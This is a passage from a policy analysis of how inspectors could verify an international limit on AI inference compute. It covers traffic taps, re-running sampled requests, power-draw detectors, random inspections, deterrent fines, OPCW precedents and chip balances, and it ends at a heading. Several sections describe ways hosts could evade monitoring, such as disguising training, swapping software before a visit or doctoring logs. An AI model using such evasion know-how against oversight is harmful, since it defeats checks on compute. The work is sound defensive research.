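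If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the auditor checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, the auditor has a 96% chance of catching a provider that falsified one record in a thousand. If 6% of the records were false, 49 checks would give a 95% chance. A very large provider needs no more checks than a small one, because the chance doesn't depend on total traffic. But the formula gives every record equal weight, and some records cover far more compute than others. Auditors who care about chip-hours would have to draw records in proportion to compute, as Dean and Larsen do with projects.

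Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters copy the light in the fibre so that the provider can see everything the auditor receives. The design is meant for sites with 100,000 chips or more, and its designers think a small group of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design covers only what passes through the monitored cables, so other methods are needed for undeclared data centres and the physical security of the site.

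The scheme conflicts with customers' privacy because, although inspectors see only hashes, the provider has to store the original data for as long as the agreement requires. Zero-data-retention contracts prohibit this, so the agreement must either override them or leave that traffic unchecked. Storage would also cost money. When a provider streams an answer token by token, each token carries about 200 bytes of packaging, so a billion tokens would take up about 200 gigabytes.

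MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes taps like these the default way to gather evidence and assigns the checking to separate facilities with no network connection. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of the same text, explains that checking a random sample could be enough, because the auditor needs to catch a cheating provider only once. But a mismatch can also have an innocent technical cause, and a provider caught cheating could use that as an excuse.

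### Re-running a sample of the work

Once the data are in the secure facility, the auditor can run the declared model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output. A match shows that the provider did the work it logged, but does not reveal any work missing from the log.

A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Chips round off numbers, and small differences in the order of the arithmetic change the rounding. Once one token differs, the rest of the text can differ too. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which a large model answered one question 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and produced 80 different outputs.

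One solution is to accept approximate matches and look for systematic differences. *DiFR* compresses some of the model's internal numbers into a fingerprint, which the auditor compares with a fingerprint from the re-run. Two tokens of output were enough to tell almost perfectly whether a provider had reduced the model's weights to four bits each. A model reduced in this way is cheaper to run, so auditors need to know which version a provider served to judge whether its declared chip-hours are plausible. A provider that always serves the wrong version will show up in any random sample.

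Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, aims for an exact match, because any tolerance in the comparison leaves room for undeclared computing. He found that two common inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers, repeat their results exactly if the auditor has the right information about the original run, even when the provider leaves off the settings that make results repeatable but slow the service down. The auditor doesn't need identical chips, since Cankaya's software reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA chips. He tested NVIDIA hardware, and the same work would be needed for providers that run models on Google's or Amazon's chips.

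Trade secrets limit this check more than rounding does. To re-run a request, the facility needs the customer's text and the model's weights, possibly the company's most valuable asset. Some recent chips, including the H100, offer confidential computing, which keeps data hidden during processing and can be used to verify which program ran. The Oxford group thinks this already works on a limited scale for low-sensitivity work, but that extremely sensitive work will need serious investment in data-centre security and verification facilities. MIRI's fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove that a computation ran correctly without revealing its contents. Ansari estimates that the extra computing these proofs need for frontier models is orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable. Until there is a facility that rival companies or governments will trust with their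 weights, auditors could re-run only the less sensitive work, probably starting with open-weight models.

### Reading power and current

An inspector can measure a chip's power draw from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of one NVIDIA H200 and trained a program to tell from it whether the chip was doing training, inference or other computing. The program was 97% accurate, including on models it hadn't seen before. Training is especially recognisable because the chip updates the model's weights at regular intervals.

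A chip's built-in sensors work about as well and need no extra equipment, but the operator could falsify their readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), by Rahman and Tajdari, used them on 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 of other kinds. Its classifier was 98% accurate across nine types of chip. Both classifiers did much worse against some disguises they hadn't been trained on. In the worst case, Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43%. Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to between 48% and 88%, although a further test brought it back to at least 98%.

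Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to detect disguised training without having to anticipate the disguises. He clamped a sensor to the supply cable of a single H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained the detector only on permitted activity, which was inference and idle time, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, disguised or not. When he mixed short bursts of training into inference, it caught all 188 of them, usually within about three seconds.

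The method depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. A corrupted recording can make the detector miss training without any sign of trouble. An incomplete one is easier to notice because it causes false alarms. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A provider that launches new models every few weeks would therefore need inspectors to make new recordings each time.

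False alarms could also be a problem on a large scale. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour, though one alarm is far too few to establish a rate. Inspectors could look for alarms that cluster on neighbouring chips instead of investigating each one, but Kimpson tested only one chip, running a small model.

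For an inference limit, these methods can show that chips declared as serving customers aren't training a model and that idle chips are really idle, as the bookkeeping requires. None of the studies tested whether the methods can distinguish an agent doing AI research from one answering customers, and the two may look much the same from outside.

Power readings are much less useful for working out how much computing took place, because the energy an operation uses varies with how the chip performs it. If an operation takes between 0.8 and 1 units of energy, a reading of 100 units could mean anything from 100 to 125 operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the real range on NVIDIA A100 chips. They calculated that, in the worst case, a power reading could fail to rule out hidden computing equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared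 capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because a chip's capacity depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. A deliberate attempt to hide computing reached at least 0.41 times the declared capacity.

The figure fell to 0.059 under the tightest conditions considered, which include letting inspectors re-run the declared work in known operating conditions. That result still depends on the assumption that the declared work really ran, so inspectors would have to check that first.

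Evidence for whole data centres is more limited. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study that measured how often power-based detection misclassifies other computing as training. The single-chip experiments have begun to provide such measurements. For entire sites, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses simulated readings from a model that other researchers developed to study electricity grid stability.

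### What providers already run

Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty mechanisms as having a basis in existing commercial products, including all seven that enforce rules, such as usage limits and off-switches. Nine of the twenty bear most directly on accounting. For each of these, he considered twelve kinds of adversary, with three levels of capability in each of four roles (the model's developer, the host, the user, and someone who modifies the model). The last column shows how many of the applicable kinds each mechanism handles adequately.

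| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate against |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the tokens in each request | in production | 3 of 6 |
| Counting reasoning and reused tokens separately | in production | 3 of 8 |
| Recording which region served a request | in production | 2 of 6 |
| Tracing requests to an account | in production | 2 of 6 |
| Classifying work from a model's internal activity | 2–3 years away | 0 of 8 |
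| Proving which model ran, using secure hardware | 2–3 years away | 2 of 9 |
| Attaching a hardware-backed certificate to each output | 5–10 years away | 0 of 9 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 5–10 years away | 0 of 3 |
| Measuring the power each request uses | no product | 0 of 6 |

The four in production are mostly billing and account-management tools, and record what the provider says happened. The ones that would prove to an outsider what happened are years away. Ansari rates power monitoring as speculative because no vendor sells energy accounting for individual requests. His rating doesn't cover sensors that monitor a whole chip from outside, like Kimpson's.

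An auditor could check a provider's billing records by asking a sample of customers for the token counts the provider sent them and comparing them with the provider's records. This works only for inference sold to outsiders. When a company runs its own agents on its own chips, nobody outside the company has a copy of the token counts, and this is the inference that is most important to count when enforcing a cap on AI research.

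Neither token counts nor secure hardware would be enough to expose a provider whose government helped it falsify its records, because none of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a state. Inspectors would have to rely more on equipment they control.

### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen consider the basic procedure too weak, but argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error in a company's disclosure to about 6%, even if the company tries hard to cheat. The figure is an estimate for their proposed system, which no published trial appears to have tested at a working company.

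The closest measurement is Kimpson and colleagues' 0.059, but it doesn't confirm Dean and Larsen's estimate of how wrong a company's accounts could be. Kimpson and colleagues measured how many extra operations could go undetected in a power reading on a particular chip. A company could run exactly the operations it declared and still record research hours as customer service.

A 6% error matters most when the limit is low. If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap allows.

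For the 20 largest providers in the invented fleet, a 6% error comes to 480,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much as the 500,000 in the whole unmonitored tail. This worst case assumes that every provider's error is at the limit and in the same direction. The errors would partly cancel out if they were honest mistakes, but not if providers were cheating.

The two amounts are also spread differently. The average large provider has 400,000 H100-equivalents, so its 6% is 24,000, as much as 48 hosts with 500 each. Those chips belong to one company, which may already have a frontier model and the staff to use it, whereas someone would have to bring together the 500,000 from many small operators before they could do as much.

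For the same reason, better audits may be more useful than a lower threshold. Cutting the error at the 20 largest providers from 6% to 3.5% would account for another 200,000 H100-equivalents. Lowering the threshold from 500 to 50 would bring in about as many, but inspectors would have more hosts to check.

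## Declarations and random spot checks for mid-sized hosts

The invented fleet's 400 mid-sized hosts average about 3,750 H100-equivalents each. Network taps and resident auditors at all of them would probably cost far more per chip than at the 20 largest providers, so this tier relies on declarations and random visits. Hosts can file false declarations at almost no expense, so the arrangement works only if they expect to lose more by lying than they would gain.

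### What a host would declare

A useful declaration contains facts that an inspector can later check. The host would name its owner and give the address of every site, the model and serial number of every AI chip, and its total capacity in H100-equivalents. It would also state which models it ran and how many chip-hours went to outside customers, its own inference, training and idle time. Hosts that rent out whole machines and don't know what their customers run could declare only each customer's name and chip-hours, so inspectors would have to get the rest from the customers.

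The closest working model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997. It requires governments to declare thousands of chemical plants that have nothing to do with weapons. According to the US *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the purpose is to identify plants capable of making chemical agents or their ingredients. Inspectors could likewise use a list of hosts to locate capacity, even if they learned little from it about how that capacity was used.

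Governments file these chemical declarations every year. A chemical plant takes years to build, but a host can double its capacity in the time it takes to install new racks, so a yearly filing could be badly out of date by the time inspectors used it. A quarterly declaration, as in the MIRI draft, seems a reasonable minimum, with an extra notice whenever a host grows by more than, say, 20%.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the Convention's inspections. Its *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011), which sets out how inspectors choose plants, notes that a late declaration can keep a plant out of the draw. Only 76 of 102 governments met the 2024 deadline for declaring the previous year's activities (OPCW, 2025). An inference agreement could remove the advantage of filing late by automatically entering late filers in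 the draw, using their last known capacity.

Inspectors could also compare chip makers' declarations of the chips they sold to each host with the hosts' declarations of the chips they bought. In a similar check of chemical declarations for 2023, OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 reported transfers of the Convention's listed chemicals in quantities above the declaration threshold. Chips should be easier to reconcile than bulk chemicals because each chip has its own serial number. Even so, a 70% discrepancy rate in a long-established system suggests that a mismatch by itself is weak evidence of cheating.

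### What one visit can confirm

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors could examine at a data centre. They could match the chips' identifiers to the declared inventory, add up the site's computing power, look for signs of tampering and read any activity logs that the chips keep. These checks were designed to catch banned training runs and illegal data centres, and the paper leaves the detection of unauthorised inference to future work. The hardware checks would work unchanged for an inference limit. Checking logs would be harder, because the agreement would first have to require chips that keep them.

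Counting chips needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately, with visitors counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Cameras would keep a single count useful for much longer, as would tamper-evident seals like those nuclear inspectors put on containers of material. The New START treaty is an encouraging precedent. It gave the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each, mostly to count and identify specific weapons. Wasil and colleagues see its small number of tightly structured visits as a model for data centres.

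Inspectors would learn less about what the chips do. At an ordinary chemical plant, OPCW inspectors ask for production records, batch logs and a complete list of the chemicals on site. They use the logs to test whether the production figures are consistent, and the list to confirm that the most dangerous chemicals are absent. At a host, inspectors could use invoices, electricity bills and customer records to test whether the declared chip-hours are plausible, and search the servers' model files for any model the host shouldn't have. They could also re-run a few logged jobs on open-weight models.

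If the inspectors saw every room, one visit could therefore confirm the chip count with fairly high confidence. It could also show whether the paperwork is consistent, but it would reveal much less about what the chips were doing the month before. Wasil and colleagues name hidden hardware and doctored logs as the obvious ways to defeat a data-centre inspection, and a host has more opportunity to doctor logs when it knows a visit will last only a few days.

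### The odds of finding a false declaration

Suppose that *r* of *N* hosts have filed false declarations and inspectors visit *n* hosts chosen at random. Let C(*N*, *n*) be the number of ways to choose *n* hosts from *N*. Of these possible selections, C(*N* − *r*, *n*) contain no false host, so the chance of visiting at least one is

1 − C(*N* − *r*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Considering the false hosts one at a time gives the same answer. Inspectors visit 60 of the 400 hosts each year, so they miss the first false host with probability 340/400. If they miss it, 339 of the other 399 hosts are also unvisited, so they miss the second with probability 339/399, and so on. With eight false hosts, the eight fractions multiply to about 0.27, so inspectors have a 73% chance of visiting at least one.

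That figure assumes that every visit to a false host exposes it. If a visit succeeds with probability *q*, inspectors expose any particular false host with probability *qn*/*N*. The chance of exposing at least one is then very close to

1 − (1 − *qn*/*N*)^*r*

If *q* is 70%, each host that made a false declaration has a 10.5% chance of exposure (0.7 × 60/400), and the chance that inspectors expose at least one of the eight falls to about 59%. The 70% is an assumption, as nobody appears to have tested how often inspectors would recognise a false declaration at a working inference host.

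| False declarations among 400 hosts | Chance of exposing at least one, perfect inspections | Chance if each visit catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 28% | 20% |
| 4 | 48% | 36% |
| 8 | 73% | 59% |
| 16 | 93% | 83% |

If eight hosts have made false declarations, a 95% chance of catching at least one in a year requires 124 visits, assuming a visit always detects a false declaration. If a visit detects one only 70% of the time, nearly 180 are needed. If only one host has made a false declaration, a 95% chance of catching it requires 380 visits even with perfect detection, which is almost the whole tier.

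Although 60 imperfect visits have a 59% chance of exposing at least one of the eight false hosts, they would expose fewer than one on average. If one company or government controls all eight, exposing one could lead inspectors to the others, so the controller faces roughly a 59% risk. If the hosts are unconnected, each faces a risk of only 10.5%, and catching one would have little effect on the rest.

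A year without any findings is also limited evidence that the declarations are true. If all 60 inspections were perfect, inspectors could say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 18 of the 400 declarations were false, because 18 hosts with false declarations would still have a 5% chance of escaping every visit. If each visit had a 70% chance of catching a false declaration, the limit would rise to about 26. If 26 hosts of average size each hid as many chips as they declared, they would be hiding 97,500 H100-equivalents, or about 1% of the world total.

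The same formula applies inside a data centre. The average host's 3,750 H100s would fill about 470 eight-chip servers. If 5% of the servers on the floor were missing from the declaration, inspectors who checked the serial numbers of 55 servers at random would have about a 95% chance of finding one. They could do this in a day or so, but they would miss any server the host had moved to another building.

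### The fine that would deter a host

A single host cares about its own risk, which is 15% a year with perfect inspections and 10.5% with imperfect ones. Let *p* be this detection probability. Suppose that the host would gain *G* from a year of cheating and that, if inspectors expose it, it loses the gain and pays a fine *F*. Its average profit from cheating is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*, which is negative when

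*F* > *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If the chance of detection is 15%, the fine has to exceed 5.7 times the host's gain to deter a violation. At 10.5%, it has to exceed 8.5 times. If the host could keep the gain after being caught, these multiples would rise to 6.7 and 9.5.

Such fines may be more than a host can pay. A host that hides 1,000 H100-equivalents and earns $2 an hour from each after costs would make $17.5 million a year. The fine would have to exceed $99 million at 15% and about $149 million at 10.5%. At the mid-2025 price of roughly $31,000 a chip, the average mid-sized host's entire declared fleet cost about $117 million. Raising a fine above the host's total assets adds no deterrence unless its parent company is also liable. Seizing the hidden chips or barring the host from buying more could hurt it more than a fine it would escape through bankruptcy.

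Longer-lasting evidence would lower the required fine. If inspectors can detect this year's cheating at any visit in the next five years, and each year's draw is independent, a 10.5% chance of detection each year becomes about 43% over the five years. The fine then only has to exceed 1.3 times the gain. Keeping reliable records for five years may be cheaper than quadrupling the number of inspectors, but detecting cheating later doesn't undo whatever the host did with the chips in the meantime.

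The inequality works best for hosts that cheat for money. A company that wants to run research agents in secret might value the results far above the rental price of the chips, and a government that hides capacity wouldn't fine itself. In those cases, *G* is hard to estimate and the penalty would have to be something other than money.

### Why hosts must not predict their inspections

Game theorists study this kind of contest as an inspection game. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, who surveyed the field in 2002, describe a model in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party follows the rules. In the simplest version, a host decides whether to cheat and an inspector decides whether to visit, and neither knows the other's choice. No fixed plan is stable. If the inspector always visits, the host complies and the visits waste money, but if the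 inspector then stops visiting, the host cheats. As a result, the host cheats with some probability and the inspector visits with some probability.

Suppose that a visit costs the inspector *c* and always prevents the damage *D* that undetected cheating would do. The inspector has no preference between visiting and staying away when the host cheats with probability *c*/*D*. The host has no preference between cheating and complying when the detection probability is *G*/(*G* + *F*), which is the deterrence inequality rearranged. In this version, a larger fine allows the inspector to visit less often but does not change the host's rate of cheating, which stays at *c*/*D*.

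An inspectorate can do better by announcing its inspection rate in advance and keeping to it. If hosts expect 60 visits a year regardless of last year's findings, and the fine is large enough at that rate, complying pays better than cheating. Avenhaus and colleagues call this inspector leadership. This approach depends on a budget that governments can't quietly cut after a few clean years.

The inspection rate can be public, but the targets have to stay secret. Inspecting the 400 hosts in a fixed order at 60 a year would take almost seven years and still average one visit per host in that period, but a host that had just been visited would know it was safe from inspection for more than six years. With a fresh random draw every year, it would face the same 15% chance of inspection the following January. Hosts also need to trust that inspectors aren't deliberately choosing rivals' companies,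 so each side could contribute a random number to the draw, which prevents either from controlling the result.

### Random or risk-based selection

Inspectors will usually have some idea which hosts deserve attention. A host might use far more electricity than its declared chips need, or a chip maker's records might show deliveries that the host did not declare. Targeting such hosts catches more cheats if these signs are reliable, but gives the other hosts less reason to fear a visit.

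Suppose that inspectors rate 80 of the 400 hosts as high-risk, visit 40 of them, and spend the remaining 20 visits on the other 320. If five of the eight false hosts are in the high-risk group, perfect inspections have a 98% chance of finding at least one, compared with 73% if all 60 visits are drawn evenly from the 400 hosts. If the false hosts learn how the rating works and all eight stay out of the high-risk group, the chance drops to about 41%. Each low-rated host would then face a 6.25% chance of a visit, and the fine needed to deter it would rise from 5.7 to 15 times its gain.

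Ratings of a host's importance are more useful when they rely on facts that the host doesn't control, such as electricity use and chip sales. A rating based on the host's own declaration gives it a reason to understate its capacity, because a host that hides half its chips also looks less important. The best approach is probably to use part of the inspection budget on highly rated hosts and the rest on a random draw that gives every host the same chance, with a published minimum chance of inspection for each. The draw could instead set each host's odds in proportion to its capacity. Inspections prompted by a specific suspicion would need their own budget, or a few tip-offs could use up the random inspections.

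### How the chemical weapons inspectors do it

The Chemical Weapons Convention has dealt with the same problem for almost three decades. Its strictest rules cover three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that have been used as weapons or could help make them. It also covers ordinary plants that make organic chemicals for products such as plastics and medicines. A government must declare any site that made more than 200 tonnes of these organic chemicals in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons. Routine inspections start at 200 tonnes, so a few smaller plants are declared but never routinely inspected.

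At the end of 2024, governments had declared 4,617 ordinary plants in 80 countries, of which 4,441 were large enough for inspection. The OPCW inspected 137 of them that year, or 3%, spending 1,141 inspector-days, a little over eight per plant. It inspected 18% of the sites that handle the more dangerous chemicals on the second list, spending about 18 inspector-days on each. At the rate for ordinary plants, 60 visits a year to inference hosts would take only about 500 inspector-days, though counting thousands of chips might take longer than reading a plant's records.

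A chemical plant is far less likely to be inspected than a host in the invented fleet. If inspectors visited only 3% of the 400 hosts, or 12 a year, they would have a 22% chance of finding at least one of eight false declarations, even with perfect inspections. To deter cheating, the fine would have to exceed 32 times the gain from a false declaration. Low inspection odds may be tolerable for ordinary chemical plants because their owners usually have little to gain from secretly making weapons, but a binding cap on inference would give every host with willing customers a reason to hide chips.

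#### How OPCW chooses the plants

OPCW mixes chance with a relevance score, which multiplies five factors:

- the number of production units on the site, raised to the power of 1.5
- 3 if the site makes between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year, otherwise 1
- 1, 3 or 7 for the type of product
- 7 if any unit makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, otherwise 1
- the years since the last inspection divided by ten, or 1 if there has been none in the past ten years.

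A never-inspected site with four units and the highest values on the other factors scores 1,176, while a small, simple plant scores 1. The first site would score about 118 if inspectors had visited it last year.

OPCW then divides each country's never-inspected plants into thirds by score, and pools the thirds across countries. Under the 2011 rules, 85% of first inspections go to the pool with the highest scores, 10% to the middle pool and 5% to the lowest, which OPCW describes as a balance between targeting and deterrence. A separate share of ordinary-plant inspections goes to plants that inspectors have seen before. This share was 5% from 2005 to 2011, and OPCW raised it to 20% for 2015.

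The targeting is moderately effective. In OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), high-scoring plants made up 22% of those open to inspection in 2022 and received 40% of the planned visits, which made them about 2.4 times as likely as other plants to receive one. Almost all of the effect came from dividing plants into pools, and the score had little influence on which plants the draw picked within a pool. The score also depends almost entirely on what governments declare, so a false declaration could lower it.

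Diplomacy has also shaped the draw. Half of a plant's chance of being drawn depends on how many plants its country has in the pool. Each country gets one point plus half the square root of that number, so a country with 100 plants gets six points and a country with four gets two. On this half of the calculation, each plant in the country with four is about eight times as likely to be drawn. A similar rule for inference would make checks less likely for each host in the countries with the most hosts, probably including the United States and China.

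The Convention also limits visits to two a year for any plant. The yearly limit for a country is 20 visits or three plus 5% of its declared plants, whichever is lower. If 200 of the 400 mid-sized hosts were in one country, the limit there would be 13 visits. Each host would face a 6.5% risk of inspection instead of 15%, and the required fine would rise to more than 14 times the gain. After the thirteenth visit, every other host in the country would know it was safe from routine inspection until January. In some countries the OPCW's draw has reached the limit, and the surplus inspections have gone to other countries.

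The OPCW has also made repeat visits less likely. After some governments complained about plants being inspected in short succession, it changed its selection method in 2019, and the plan for 2022 included only 16 plants that inspectors had visited before. This spreads the burden more fairly but gives a plant that has just passed an inspection good reason to expect several years without another. An inference agreement would do better to keep a minimum chance of an immediate second visit.

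#### What the inspections have found

OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024, including those at sites handling listed chemicals, and recorded no "uncertainties", its category for unresolved doubts about compliance. It found issues that needed further attention in 11 inspections and recommended that governments add information to their declarations in 108. Three visits to ordinary plants were unnecessary because the sites were subject to inspection only as a result of errors in their declarations.

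On this evidence, the inspections mostly correct paperwork. We can't tell from the results whether cheating is rare at ordinary plants or the visits miss it. Even if the 137 ordinary plants had been a uniform random sample and every visit was sure to expose cheating, a year with no violations found would still be compatible with violations at about 2% of the 4,441 plants, or 96 plants. Frequent honest errors would also limit the use of the fine. If more than half of the inspected hosts had incomplete declarations, a penalty of 8.5 times the gain would have to apply only to deliberate concealment, which is harder to prove than a wrong number.

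The number of inspections has also varied too much for reliable deterrence. The OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections every year from 2015 to 2019, but 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, the first years of the pandemic. The number had recovered to 200 by 2024. A similar fall would cut the invented fleet's 60 visits to about 20. With perfect inspections, the chance of finding at least one of eight hosts with false declarations would drop to 34%. The fine would have to be 19 times the gain to deter cheating, so a penalty set for normal years would be far too small.

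The OPCW could soon face another shortfall. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports another 200 inspections in 2025, 130 of them at ordinary plants, and plans for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027. The Director-General warned that rising travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in several countries might prevent the organisation from completing the 2026 plan. Data centres are less dangerous to inspect than war zones, but their inspectors would need the same visas and steady funding from the same governments.

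### Where the chemical comparison fails

The OPCW gives India's National Authority, the office that handles its visits to Indian plants, at least 120 hours' notice before inspecting an ordinary chemical plant. The minimum is 48 hours for sites with chemicals on the OPCW's second list and 24 hours for those with chemicals on the first list, which covers the most dangerous. Five days may be enough to clean a plant, but emptying vessels and replacing equipment is slow, and workers tend to notice.

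A host can stop a forbidden job in seconds and load a permitted model within minutes. It could run an undeclared research service all year, replace it with a permitted chatbot when it received notice of an inspection, and restore the service after the inspectors left. Cutting the notice to an hour would help inspectors catch a host moving chips out of the building, but it would do almost nothing to help them catch a software swap.

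Chemicals also leave traces. In August 2025, eight months after the Assad government fell, an OPCW team took a sample at an undeclared Syrian site, and the sample tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and the substances it breaks down into. Inspectors rarely sample at industrial plants (they did so at only 6 of the 200 in 2024), but the possibility may deter violations. A chip retains no trace of the model it ran last month. Once the host has deleted the weights and the logs, inspectors can rely only on the host's account and any records its customers kept.

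Physical evidence can disappear too when a visit is slow to arrange. In August 2025, the OPCW learned of 75 undeclared cylinders, possibly chemical weapons, at a military base near Aleppo and asked the Syrian authorities to keep them there. Poor security delayed the visit until January 2026. By then the cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials said they had been destroyed at a scrapyard in December. A host would need far less time to delete evidence.

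For inference, inspectors therefore need records that a host can't rewrite after it receives notice. A mid-sized host could send the inspectorate a hash of its activity log every hour, as the large providers' network taps would do for traffic. During a visit, inspectors would pick hours at random from the past year and check that the logs still matched the hashes. This would expose later changes to the logs for those hours, but not entries that were false when written, so inspectors would also have to compare the logs with evidence such as electricity readings and customers' own records.

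Some limits can be built into the hardware so that they persist between visits. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips so that, for example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside world. Each group could still serve text to customers, because text requires little data transfer, but it couldn't contribute much to a large training run spread over many sites. An inspector could check and seal the wiring in one visit. This would be very useful for stopping hosts from training in secret, but inspectors couldn't use it to tell how much inference a host does or for whom, because the design deliberately leaves text inference unrestricted.

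## Measuring and shrinking the unmonitored remainder

Inspectors choose hosts for random visits from those that filed declarations, so they will never visit a host that ignored the duty to file. To estimate how much capacity such hosts hold, inspectors have to start from the chips.

### What makes up the remainder

In the invented fleet, the exempt operators below the threshold of 500 hold 500,000 H100-equivalents. Some hosts above the threshold will also fail to register, and nobody knows how much capacity they hold. Errors in the monitored tiers add to the unmonitored capacity, by up to 480,000 H100-equivalents at the 20 largest providers.

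Each part of the unmonitored remainder needs its own remedy. Lowering the monitoring threshold brings in exempt operators but not hosts that ignore the threshold, and better audits help only at hosts that inspectors already know about. The parts are also easy to confuse. An unregistered host with 5,000 chips could pose as a dozen exempt operators, and chips that a large provider leaves off its inventory look much like chips sold to small buyers.

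### The chip balance

The chip balance is a subtraction. Analysts take every AI chip ever made, then remove those that no longer work and those that hosts have declared. The chips left over must belong to someone who hasn't declared them. For a single country, analysts also add imports and subtract exports:

undeclared = made + imported − exported − retired − declared

Production is the easiest figure to establish because few companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of where enforcement of AI agreements would break down, points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and that only three firms make the high-speed memory AI chips need.

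If hosts above the line hold 9.5 million H100-equivalents but declare only 9.3 million, a balance for the invented fleet might look like this.

| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Sold by chip makers to date | 11.0 million |
| Retired | −1.0 million |
| Declared by hosts above the line | −9.3 million |
| Left over | 0.7 million |
| Estimated holdings of exempt operators | −0.5 million |
| Probably undeclared | 0.2 million |

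The result is less than 2% of the 11 million the analysts started with, so a small error in any of the large entries can be larger than the result itself. The balance also cannot detect a host that declares all its chips but lies about their use.

The estimate for exempt operators would have to come from sales records. Analysts could add up sales to small buyers, then visit a random sample of them to see how many chips they still have. Scher and colleagues ask governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, partly because they expect few chips to remain unlisted once officials have listed every cluster above 16. With a threshold of 500, half a million chips would remain unlisted, so sellers would need to register even small sales.

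#### Where the errors come from

Simple bookkeeping mistakes can be as large as the quantity analysts are looking for. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, records one from April in its *Changelog* (2026). It had not subtracted the cloud company Oracle's NVIDIA chips from its "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. In the invented balance, a 5% error in sales comes to 550,000, nearly three times the undeclared amount.

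The dates of the records matter more because chip sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, roughly a fifth of all the capacity ever sold was sold in the last three months, and about 7% in the last month. If chip makers' records ran one month later than hosts' declarations, the balance would show a false gap larger than the exempt tail. To avoid this, all parties would need the same cut-off date and a separate entry for chips in transit. The MIRI draft would provide most of the information for that entry, because it requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips.

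Converting chips to H100-equivalents adds another error. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI counts these as 2 million H100-equivalents. If the conversion ratio were 10% too high, the balance would be off by about 200,000 H100-equivalents from one product in one quarter. Analysts could avoid this by keeping a separate balance for each chip model, matching chips by serial number, and converting only the final result.

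Retired chips are hard to count because a host can report a chip as scrapped and then sell it. Scher and colleagues would treat broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction. Without such certificates, analysts would have to assume an annual failure rate, and an error of one percentage point in that rate would change the hypothetical chip balance by about 110,000 a year.

Unrecorded exports can distort a national balance even if the world balance is right. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although two countries' trade statistics can differ for reasons other than smuggling. A balance for Malaysia based on its own records would include servers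 that had already left.

Finally, the balance covers only the chips that the agreement defines as AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report says that most ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards are too weak to need monitoring for now, but that states will eventually have to revise the definition. They may have to revise it sooner for inference, because compressed models can run on consumer hardware.

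#### What the balance shows today

Real figures are rougher than the invented ones. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

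The figure of one million is a judgement, and it is about as large as the error Epoch corrected in April. It would also be a poor guide to what an agreement could achieve, because Epoch works from public sources and can't compel anyone to answer its questions.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch had located the data centres for only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although its project was limited to large sites with plenty of public documentation. Under an agreement, the owners of the 15.7 million would have to provide addresses, and inspectors could concentrate on the rest.

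### How many chips smugglers have moved

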